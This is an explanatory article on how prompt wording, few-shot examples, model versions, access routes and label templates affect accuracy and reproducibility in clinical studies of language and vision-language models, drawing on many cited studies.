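# Reporting Prompts, Prompt Optimisation and Model Versions in Clinical Studies of Language and Vision-Language Models

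## What a clinical study of a language model tests

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and generates text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images together with text, so a user can submit a chest radiograph and ask a question about it. Clinical studies measure how well these models do a medical task, such as answering an examination question, naming a diagnosis or copying a tumour's size out of a report. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up 65.7% of the models evaluated.

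A clinical study of a language model usually reports an accuracy, such as 80% of questions answered correctly. That figure applies to one version of the model, given one wording of the task, with certain settings, through a website or an API, on certain dates. The researchers choose some of these conditions, and the model's provider chooses others, which it may change without telling users.

### From input to answer

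Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in a text from the words before it (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*). More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Unreal!", for example, may be split into three tokens (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*).

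*Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that describes a patient with fever, cough and shortness of breath and ends with "The most likely diagnosis is". In this example, the model assigns separate probabilities to "pneumonia", "COVID-19" and "pneumothorax". The software draws one word, usually but not always the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

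A VLM generates its answer in the same way, after software has converted the image into numbers that the model can process alongside the words. VLMs are attractive for medicine because radiologists also combine what they see in images with other information, such as clinical notes, laboratory results and the patient's history (*Multimodal Large Language Models in Medical Imaging*, 2025).

Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers. Asking the model a question does not change them. Researchers who want better answers can train the model further on medical data, which changes the weights, or keep the weights fixed and change the input.

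### What a prompt contains

The prompt is all the text the model receives with a case. Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024), in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, used prompts with two parts. In a fixed preamble, they told the model that an experiment was comparing its diagnoses with those of human experts, asked for the correct answer rather than a broad category, and told it not to explain its reasoning. The patient's case followed. In one arm of the study, this was the opening section of a case report from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, word for word. In another, software picked out standard medical terms from the report and inserted them into slots in a fixed template, which produced sentences such as "Three months before admission, the patient presented with Splenomegaly and Cholelithiasis" (an enlarged spleen and gallstones).

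Prompts can also contain solved examples. A few-shot prompt includes a few, each with its correct answer, before the new case, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. Many prompts also specify an answer format, such as a single letter. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the provider, the product or the researcher, may come before the user's text. Researchers who write their own often begin with "You are an experienced physician".

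### Chat products, APIs and model names

Most people use LLMs through chat products such as the ChatGPT website, which add their own features to the model. Park and colleagues list hidden system prompts, memory that carries over between sessions, and little or no control over temperature. Each answer also depends on the earlier exchanges in the session. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt, which it revises periodically. It publishes one version for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions for other chats.

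An API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, removes much of this. Each request is independent unless the researcher includes earlier exchanges, and Anthropic's revisions to the app prompt do not affect it. Pasting a hundred questions into one chat conversation is therefore a different experiment from sending a hundred separate API requests, even if both papers name the same model.

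Chat products and APIs both give access to hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. Researchers can instead download the parameters of an open-weight model, store them and run the model locally. Running a model locally takes hardware and technical skill, but the provider cannot change the researchers' copy.

With a hosted model, the version tested also depends on the name used in the request. That name may be a snapshot, which identifies one fixed version, or an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page lists the general name gpt-4 and two snapshots, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, and explains that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent. Some aliases are updated often. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new versions behind the name chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026.

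A reader cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. Google has "latest" names, which it switches to a new model with every release after two weeks' notice by email, and "stable" names, which it says usually do not change.

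Even a snapshot's behaviour can change. Anthropic keeps the weights behind an identifier constant but may change the surrounding software, including the request routing, the safety filters and the code that samples each word. It says these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Snapshots can also become unavailable. OpenAI regularly retires older models, after which its standard API no longer accepts requests for them.

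### The main study designs

Chen and colleagues sorted 4,609 studies by the material researchers gave the model. Simulated scenarios accounted for 1,857 studies, exam-style tasks for 1,704, and data from real patients for only 1,048. Of the studies that used real patient data, 19 were prospective randomised trials.

Exam studies are the easiest to run, because the questions come with an answer key. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* used typical materials, 1,041 questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams, leaving out any with images, tables or charts. The researchers tested whichever version the ChatGPT website offered at the time, which was GPT-4 in September 2023 and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, write that LLMs now routinely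 exceed human performance on licensing examinations, but that it remains poorly understood how far this carries over into clinical practice.

In a diagnostic accuracy study, the model receives a case, an image or both, and the researchers compare its answer with a reference standard, the diagnosis they accept as correct. Reese and colleagues used 75 published cases and scored the model's list of diagnoses from 5 points if it contained the actual diagnosis down to 0 if nothing on it was close. Park and colleagues cite Suh and colleagues (2024), who tested four models on image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 29 April and 15 May 2024.

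Health advice has no answer key, so people usually judge it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians asked three models about their own clinical dilemmas and rated the replies. They then rated replies to a second set of questions without knowing whether each came from a model or from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. This blinding matters because knowing the source may bias the ratings.

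Extraction studies give the model a clinical document and ask for particular facts in a fixed format. The model might label sentences from clinic notes by whether they mention a patient's social circumstances, or fill in a table from a scan report. The reference standard is generally what trained readers extracted from the same documents, and disagreements among these readers limit how precisely a study can score the model.

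Randomised trials test whether people do better with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants, such as physicians, to work with or without access to an LLM, then compare the results. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 such trials published up to 3 April 2026, with 24,150 participants in total and a median of 100 per trial. When participants type their own questions, the prompt differs from person to person, and the researchers control only the system prompt and the choice of product.

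### A score belongs to a configuration

All these designs produce a number that depends on the same things. One can write it as a function:

S(model version, prompt, settings, access route, date)

The items in the brackets make up the configuration. For a study that marks answers right or wrong, S is the probability that the model, in that configuration, answers correctly on a case drawn at random from the kind of patients or questions under study. The configuration includes the date because a hosted system can change while every other item stays the same.

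A study estimates S from the share of correct answers on a finite number of cases, n. For a single run through those cases, the standard error of that share is about √(S(1 − S)/n). In their first run on the full case narratives, Reese and colleagues found the right diagnosis in the model's list for 29 of 75 cases, or 38.7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 50%. Many studies are smaller, and Chen and colleagues report that at least a quarter had samples below 30. With 30 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. These intervals cover only chance variation in which cases the researchers used and how the model answered them on that run. They apply to one configuration, so adding cases will not show what a different prompt or version would have scored.

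The name "GPT-4" does not adequately describe what a study tested. Microsoft's *gpt-4* page, in the catalogue of models on its cloud service, lists five versions under that name. The two older versions can take in 8,192 tokens at a time and the three newer ones 128,000, so a patient record that fits into one version may not fit into another. Park and colleagues make the same point about "gpt-4o", which may refer to any of three snapshots from 2024.

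Performance also differs between versions of a model and between closely related models. Reese and colleagues sent the same narrative prompts to gpt-4-0314 in July 2023 and to gpt-4-0613 at the end of August. The earlier version included the correct diagnosis in 29 of 75 cases and the later one in 19, though another passage of the paper gives 16 for the later version. They did not systematically test how much answers vary between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. On single-choice questions from Taiwan's plastic surgery board examination, *Token-splitting improves GPT-4.1 performance on plastic surgery exams* reports 63% for GPT-4, 73% for GPT-4o and 75% for GPT-4.1. The difference between the last two was within chance.

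Researchers often try several prompts before settling on one, and reporting the best prompt's score on the cases used to choose it tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a team tries each on the same 50 cases. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would reach nearly 80% by luck alone. In practice the gain is smaller, since different wordings tend to fail on the same cases. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the prompt on a development set and keep a separate test set for the final score. Park and colleagues give the example of Gu and colleagues (2024), who wrote 160 fictitious liver MRI reports, used 20 to develop their prompt and 140 to test it, and then tested it again on 72 real reports. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) fixed its questions, prompts and grading rules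 on 1 May 2026, before evaluating any of its ten systems. Separate sets are not quite enough, because someone who has seen the test cases may unintentionally write a prompt that suits them, as Park and colleagues warn.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Readers of a study want to know whether its result is reproducible, and the word covers three questions that call for different experiments.

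Repeatability is whether the same configuration gives the same answers again, which researchers test by running the same cases more than once. The overall score can be stable even when answers to individual cases change. In *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, researchers entered 450 questions into ChatGPT 4 three times and got 86.4%, 85.8% and 84.9% correct, a difference well within chance. But the model answered only 77.8% of the questions correctly in all three rounds, and another 14.7% correctly in one or two. A student or doctor who asked one of those 14.7% once could have received either a right answer or a wrong one.

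A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the wording or model version. Researchers test this by varying the configuration on purpose. Park and colleagues mention a radiology study in which replacing "Determine" with "Calculate" in a request for a standard liver-lesion category led to substantially different outputs. Which changes are reasonable is a matter of judgement. Swapping one ordinary verb for another is surely reasonable, but deleting half the instructions creates a different task. A locally run model with no randomness in its settings can be almost perfectly repeatable and still lack robustness if it consistently gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to another.

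A result is generalisable if it holds for new patients, which can only be tested on new cases. McKinney and colleagues warn that a system developed at a single hospital may fit that hospital's records too closely, and they recommend evaluation at other sites. They also recommend taking consecutive patients, because hand-picked sets tend to contain textbook presentations, while clinics see many equivocal ones. Published case reports may also have been in the model's training data, and a score that depends partly on memorised cases will not carry over to unpublished ones. When a second team repeats a study at another hospital with the original configuration, a difference in score beyond what chance would explain suggests that the change of patients caused it. If the team also rewrites the prompt and uses a newer model, as often happens once the old one is no longer available, it cannot tell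 which change affected the score.

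## How zero-shot, few-shot and template prompts change the result

A team that repeats a published study often has to write its own prompt, because the paper gives only a label such as "zero-shot". Two prompts with the same label can differ in their instructions, allowed answers and output format. Experiments on clinical text show that these differences can change a score by a few percentage points, or by far more with small models.

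### One task, four prompts

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of its discharge summaries, the notes that doctors write when a patient goes home, record asthma. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and one summary:

> Read the discharge summary below. Does the patient have asthma? Answer with one word, "present" or "absent".
>
> Summary: {text of the summary}
>
> Answer:

This prompt does not define asthma, so a patient who had it as a child and has taken no treatment since could be classified either way. The model's answer will depend on patterns in its training data rather than on the hospital's rule.

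A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and adds, say, four other summaries, each with its correct answer, before the new one. The model continues this text, so after four summaries that each end in one word, it is most likely to answer the fifth with one word. The examples can also convey the hospital's rule. If one describes childhood asthma and ends in "absent", the model becomes more likely to answer "absent" for similar patients.

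The text in curly brackets above is a slot for each new summary. Zero-shot and few-shot prompts can both be templates. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) used a single template for both, with slots for the examples, the question and the answer choices. It left the examples slot empty for zero-shot tests and put five solved questions in it for few-shot tests. Clinical templates can have more slots. *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* used tags to mark off the model's role, the examples, the task, information from an anaesthesia textbook and the output format. It tested the template with and without the examples and the textbook material, in all four combinations.

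With a step-by-step prompt, researchers ask the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique, using solved examples that spelled out each step. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler zero-shot version that adds only the phrase "Let's think step by step". In the asthma task, the model might write that the patient uses an inhaler, then that the inhaler is for a different lung disease, and then "absent". Because the model predicts each word from the text so far, the reasoning can change the final answer. The researchers also have to find the answer at the end of a paragraph instead of reading a single word.

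Zero-shot prompts are the most common in medical research. Zaghir, Naguib and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering paradigms for medical applications*, reviewed 114 papers, of which 78 used hand-written prompts. Of those 78, 49 used zero-shot prompts, 23 used few-shot prompts and 10 used prompts with a single example. Seventeen asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Researchers can also add examples to a prompt by accident. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* reports that when researchers entered medical notes by hand, the models sometimes answered from earlier notes in the session, especially similar ones. The earlier notes and the model's own answers in effect served as examples, although nobody had checked whether those answers were right. Sending each note in a separate API request avoids this.

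### How wording changes an answer

For each summary, the model assigns probabilities to "present" and "absent". A change in prompt wording is unlikely to reverse the answer if "present" has a probability of 99%, but a small shift in probability can reverse it at 55%. Wording therefore matters most in tasks where the two probabilities are often close. The overall score changes only if the number of right answers that become wrong differs from the number of wrong answers that become right.

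Instructions affect borderline cases because they can define the labels precisely or leave them unclear. According to *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, small changes in prompt wording can alter how a model interprets ambiguous clinical language. The problem is greater in mental health than in specialties with standard terms, because clinicians often describe a patient's risk in hedged or indirect language.

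*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that the choice and order of examples in few-shot prompts also affect the result. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a data extraction experiment in which reordering the prompt's contents changed accuracy by 5.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

The order of facts within a case can have a similar effect. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites Hager and colleagues, who tested versions of the open-weight model Llama 2 on 2,400 hospital cases. Changing the order of the information altered performance by 5 to 18%, and changing the phrasing altered it by 8 to 50%. A replication that keeps the original instruction but gives the facts in a different order, such as laboratory results before symptoms, therefore uses a different prompt.

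Researchers also choose which answers the prompt allows. If the asthma prompt allows only "present" and "absent", the model has to answer "absent" for a summary that never mentions asthma. If the prompt also allows "not stated", many of those summaries will move to that category, and the researchers need a reference standard with the same three categories. The order of the answers can also change the result. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a separate paper by the same first author, cites an experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the answer options were reordered.

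A prompt's wording can also affect whether scoring software can read the answer. Alkaeed gives the example of a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough and breathlessness. The prompt asked for the diagnosis in JSON, a structured format for software, under the heading "answer". With the original prompt, the model put chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) under that heading. When some of the prompt's words were replaced, it gave the same diagnosis under the heading "My answer is". A program that looks for the heading "answer" would miss it, and a study might count the case as an error. When the prompt's sentence structure was changed, the model gave a wrong diagnosis, pulmonary oedema.

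The method used to extract answers from a model's output can affect its score more than anything in the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues gave grade-school maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, with one solved example in the prompt. A program that looked for a number after four hash marks, the format used in the example, scored the model at 3.0%. When the researchers instead extracted answers by prompting the model to return only its final number, it scored 86.9%, so the 3.0% greatly understated its ability to solve the problems. With sixteen examples in the prompt, the two methods gave 81.1% and 84.5%, presumably because the model had by then learned to use the hash marks.

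### Experiments that changed only the wording

Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, tested the kinds of instructions that clinicians might write. They hired twenty medical professionals, including doctors, nurses and medical writers, and gave them a description of each task with a fictitious clinical note. Participants could word their instructions freely, as long as the instructions made the model return a valid label or a list. The researchers excluded participants whose work was poor or incomplete, which left instructions from twelve people for sixteen tasks. Ten tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a patient had asthma or would die in hospital, and six were extractions, such as listing the drugs in a note.

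They tested the instructions on seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using the same notes for every instruction within a task. For classification they reported the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For extraction they reported F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items the model found.

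The largest gaps between the best and worst instruction for a task were 0.6 in AUROC and 0.4 in F1. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a gap of 0.6 means that the worst instruction scored 0.4 or lower, which is worse than guessing. Chance widens any gap between the best and worst of twelve scores, particularly as some tasks had only 86 patients, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.6. Experience with LLMs did not reliably help, as some novices consistently wrote better instructions than experienced users. Training models on medicine did not reliably help either. Clinical Camel, a model adapted to medicine, had the highest score on drug extraction with its best instruction, but also the lowest median and the widest spread.

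Prompt wording also changed how much performance differed between groups of patients. In predicting deaths in hospital, the medical model Asclepius had an AUROC up to 0.35 lower for non-White patients than for White patients, depending on the instruction, and the gap between men and women reached 0.19. The sample included only 49 non-White patients, so the size of the racial gap is very uncertain. Still, a hospital that checked a model for such disparities with one prompt could not assume the result would hold for another.

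Some of the twelve people's instructions may have differed in meaning as well as wording. Alkaeed and colleagues tried to rule out differences in meaning. They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had an LLM rewrite each in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with lay ones or reordering the sentence. Three other models checked whether each version and its original implied each other. This left 1,776 of the 2,000 versions, and a review by two LLMs and a clinician removed 15 more.

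The researchers then tested sixteen open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the originals and the 1,761 rewordings. The answer options stayed in the same order. Instead of letting the models write freely, the researchers compared the probabilities of the five option letters and took the highest, so the same prompt always gave the same answer and any change came from the wording. For a question p with a set of rewordings V(p), they measured sensitivity as:

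(number of rewordings in V(p) with a different answer from p) / (number of rewordings in V(p))

The average was between 0.07 and 0.17, depending on the model and question set. For between 15% and 37% of questions, the model answered at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly. This percentage is higher than the average because a question has about nine chances to change, and it would rise further with more rewordings. Rephrasing the question itself and switching from clinical to lay language caused the most changes, while abbreviations and the passive voice caused fewer.

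The researchers had compressed the models to save memory. When they reran eight of them without compression, most were more stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions that switched between right and wrong fell from 20% to 12% on one question set and stayed at 26% on the other. So part of the sensitivity in such studies may come from how researchers run the model.

The patient's wording can also change the result. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested this in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers took the correct answers from physicians' recommendations on the original texts, then changed how the patient's account was written and compared the models with clinicians. On the original texts, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the clinicians 90.5%. When the researchers made the tone more colourful, GPT-4o lost 10.11 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.91.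 The model with the lowest score on the original texts never lost more than 3.62 points. The clinicians read the changed texts too and lost much less than GPT-4o from changes of tone, which suggests that a more dramatic account did not justify a different decision.

Not every test finds a large effect. Gaudio, Bliss and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for cell-free RNA diagnostic biomarker discovery*, asked models to choose genes whose activity might help to diagnose a disease from a blood sample. A short prompt gave minimal information about the disease, and a long one added advice on avoiding redundant genes and using published evidence. For each of three patient groups, they asked six models to choose 200 genes from a list, repeating the request 100 times per model. They then trained conventional statistical models on the first 100 genes of each selection and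 tested them on other patients.

Prompt length made no appreciable difference to how well the models followed the instructions, such as returning exactly 200 genes from the list. It also made no clear difference to the diagnostic results in two of the three patient groups. In the third group, where tuberculosis was compared with other respiratory illness, the long prompt significantly worsened the results of Claude Opus 4 and significantly improved those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a study of only one of these models would have reached a conclusion about long prompts that depended on which model it tested.

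In a second experiment, Gaudio and colleagues had the models build the whole diagnostic tool, running each model 50 times with information about the disease and 50 times without. OpenAI's o3 reached 76.3% accuracy on tuberculosis with the information and 77.6% without, and no difference was significant in any group for either o3 or Claude Opus 4. Repeating each prompt 50 times let them separate the effect of the prompt from the variation between runs, which is impossible with a single run per prompt.

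### When examples help

Examples help most when the task depends on definitions that the model cannot infer from a short instruction. In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, the researchers extracted information about lymphedema, a chronic swelling, from clinical notes. With zero-shot prompts, the model was often wrong about what counted as a compressive wrap, pneumatic pump or surgery, so they had to add examples or reword the prompt for these items. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) also found that descriptions and examples of each item improved extraction from dental notes. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* cites a much larger gain from adding examples, which raised F1 from 0.288 to 0.676 for extracting clinical terms from US reports of vaccine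 side effects.

Other extraction studies found little benefit from adding examples. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Identifying and Prioritizing Important Medical Jargons* found minimal differences between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, and these varied by model. In one case, Mistral 7B was given no examples and identified the terms that clinicians had marked as important, but it missed them when given examples. A review by Zaghir and colleagues found that few-shot prompts tended to do better on multiple-choice questions, but not consistently on other tasks.

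Adding instructions rather than examples can also bring modest gains. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* compared a minimal prompt with an optimised one on 236 Dutch emergency department reports. The optimised prompt could include a role for the model, an explanation of the symptom, or a limit on which section of the report to use. Sensitivity, the share of true findings that the model detected, rose from 0.810 to 0.859, and specificity, the share of absent findings that it correctly left out, rose from 0.929 to 0.943. For symptoms where no addition helped, the researchers kept the minimal prompt.

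### From Medprompt to reasoning models

The best-known case for elaborate prompts is Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). For each new question, Medprompt searched a pool of solved questions for the most similar ones and added them to the prompt as examples. The examples included step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4, and the researchers dropped any in which GPT-4 had reached the wrong answer. The model then answered the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt took the most common answer as the final one.

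With Medprompt, GPT-4 became the first model to score above 90% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It made 27% fewer errors than the best model with specialist medical training. Nori and colleagues later listed scores of 78.9% for GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt and 90.2% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The 11.3-point difference reflects both the new model version and the new prompt.

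*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested whether these gains extended beyond exam questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B made a series of decisions about each patient in 36 cases from a medical manual. Medprompt raised GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests from 30.8% to 50.7%, but lowered its score for listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. Choosing the most similar cases as examples, as Medprompt does, was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

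The study was small, with roughly 25 cases left for testing after about 30% served as examples, and few of the differences were significant. The main score also gave credit for correct options without subtracting for wrong ones, so a prompt that simply led a model to select more tests would have raised it. Even so, the 15-point drop in diagnosis is a reason to test an elaborate prompt on each task separately.

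Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, have weakened the case for Medprompt. Nori and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a zero-shot prompt. Because the model might have memorised some of these public questions, they also tested it on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 licensing exam, held after the model's training data ended. It scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

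Giving o1-preview five examples significantly lowered its score on MedQA. Across the other question sets, examples made no difference or lowered scores on average. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer still helped on every set, as it had with GPT-4.

Experiments outside medicine gave similar results. Pushkin and colleagues found that Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% when given only the problem and at most 74.2% when also given solved examples from the dataset. They attribute the drop to the model having to match the examples' style and format. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, scored 67.3% with only the problem and 81.4% when "Let's think step by step" was added. The same phrase raised Mathstral's score by only about two points. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found, on maths problems, that worked examples no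 longer improved the reasoning of strong models and mainly showed them the output format.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers everyday logical inferences. Adding examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 28.74% and that of Claude 3 Haiku by 25.08%, but barely affected most of the strongest models. Step-by-step prompts lowered the accuracy of models that already scored above 75% by an average of 11.14%, though the effect varied widely between them. Some of the early gains from step-by-step prompts may have been less general than they seemed. In a retest reported in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the largest improvement on any set of problems, with all models combined, was 2.78 percentage points, which was not significant.

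There is good evidence that strong models need fewer examples and less prompting to reason, at least on exam questions and maths, but weaker evidence that their answers no longer depend on wording. Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview one prompt that described an emergency and asked for an answer as quickly as possible, and another that told it to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt led to longer reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with it. In the triage experiment, DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, lost more than 12 percentage points under every change to the patient's text, while some models not trained to reason lost less.

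A model's size may matter more than reasoning. Alkaeed cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant sentences to clinical questions. Performance fell by 20% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 38% for Mistral, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more stable. Most of the large effects on clinical text come from smaller models like these, which hospitals can run on their own computers. There is less evidence for the large hosted models, and it soon goes out of date. The newest models in the gene selection study date from the first half of 2025, and their developers have all released stronger ones since.

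### What "we used zero-shot prompting" leaves out

If a paper reports only "we used zero-shot prompting", a replicator knows only that the prompt contained no solved examples. The paper omits the instruction, the label definitions, the allowed answers, the output format, the scoring rule and which part of each patient's record was inserted into the prompt. Without them, the replicator cannot rerun the original configuration, even if the model is open-weight and its exact parameters are still available. If results differ on new patients, the replicator cannot tell whether the patients or the new wording caused the difference.

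Comparing results across papers is also difficult. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of two competitions in which teams had to decide whether statements followed from clinical trial reports. The teams tried zero-shot, few-shot and step-by-step prompts, but with different underlying models, so their results do not show how much of any gain came from the prompt.

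Publishing the full prompt and scoring rule lets others rerun the study, but researchers need to test other wordings to show whether the result depends on the one they used. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared the original instructions for a set of language tasks with many paraphrases, using older OpenAI models. In 72.5% of cases, the original instruction scored higher than the estimated average across all paraphrases. With the model davinci, the original prompts scored 21 points higher on average. Some paraphrases did better than the original, and the ranking of the models changed with the wording. A two-point difference between two models on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

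To test paraphrases, researchers can write perhaps five or ten versions of the prompt before seeing any test scores, check that all of them ask for the same thing, and run every version on the same cases. They report the score for each version, the average and range, and the share of cases in which the answer changed. Suppose five versions of the asthma prompt score 79%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 85% on 200 summaries. The average is 82% and the range is 6 points. If the researchers had tried only the last version, they would have reported 85% with no sign that another reasonable wording gives 79%.

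Chance can produce part of such a range. All versions use the same cases, so the difference between two versions' scores depends only on the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If one version alone is right on b cases and the other alone is right on c cases, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With n = 200, b = 20 and c = 8, the difference is 6 points and the standard error is about 2.6 points. These are the best and worst of five versions, so comparing them as if they were the only two would overstate the evidence. Cochran's Q test avoids this by comparing all the versions at once. If the model's answers also vary between runs, each version needs several runs.

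Researchers can also combine the results of several prompts instead of only measuring how much they vary. Chuang and colleagues considered a single prompt generated by a small model unreliable and hard to reproduce. They had each model write 20 candidate prompts for every type of information in the dental notes, kept up to three of the best, and combined the items these found. This makes the result less dependent on one wording, but it multiplies the number of requests, and anyone replicating the study needs all the prompts kept.

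How much the spread in scores between prompts matters depends on how people will use the model. If a hospital builds one fixed prompt into its software, that prompt's score on new patients matters most, and the scores of other wordings mainly show how carefully the hospital must retest after any edit. If clinicians type their own questions, no single prompt represents them, and the range of scores across instructions from real clinicians, including the lowest, is a better estimate of what they will get.

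## Prompts for models that read medical images

A study that gives a model images has to report more than the wording of its question, because the input also includes the image file, which software has usually resized and converted, and any text that comes with it. The word "prompt" has two meanings here because there are two kinds of vision-language model. The VLMs described so far write an answer to a question about an image. A matching model instead scores how well an image fits each of several sentences, and those sentences are its prompt.

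### Label templates in matching models

Most matching models follow the design of CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's vector is more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. Medical versions train on scans paired with their radiology reports.

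To classify a chest X-ray, researchers write a sentence for each possible label, usually by inserting the label into a template such as "a chest X-ray showing {label}". The software then computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each sentence's vector. This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If sₖ is the similarity for label k, the probability of that label is:

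P(k) = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over all the labels. This function, the softmax, turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. The constant τ is also called the temperature, but it is different from the generation setting of the same name. Developers normally fix τ when training ends, and the software does no random sampling, so the same image and sentences give the same probabilities every time.

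A small τ magnifies small differences in similarity. In an invented example with τ = 0.01 and two labels, one template gives a similarity of 0.270 for "pneumonia" and 0.262 for "normal". Dividing the difference of 0.008 by τ gives 0.8, so the probability of pneumonia is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Another template gives similarities of 0.268 and 0.271, and the probability of pneumonia is about 43%. Neither similarity changed by more than 0.009, but the diagnosis changed from pneumonia to normal.

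In practice, the choice of template can have a large effect. In *Jolia*, Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues (2026) tested matching models for CT scans with eight pairs of templates, one template in each pair for the presence of a finding and one for its absence. The pairs ranged from "[label]" and "no [label]" to "this is an image of a [label]" and "this is an image with no [label]". For the models most affected by wording, the AUROC of the best and worst pairs differed by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale. The AUROC measures ranking, so the templates must have changed how these models ranked patients by their likelihood of having a finding. The AUROC of the researchers' own model, Jolia, varied by at most 4 points.

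Some of this sensitivity comes from the text used in training. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) introduced COLIPRI, a CT model trained partly on short statements that begin with "No" when a finding is absent. Its performance fell more when the test template departed from that pattern. Comparing models with a single template can therefore favour the one trained on similar wording.

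The choice of medical term matters too. *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (2025) tested how well models detect dysplasia, abnormal tissue that may become cancerous. The researchers changed only the key term in the prompt, from "dysplasia" to "atypia" or "precancerous". The best prompt differed between models.

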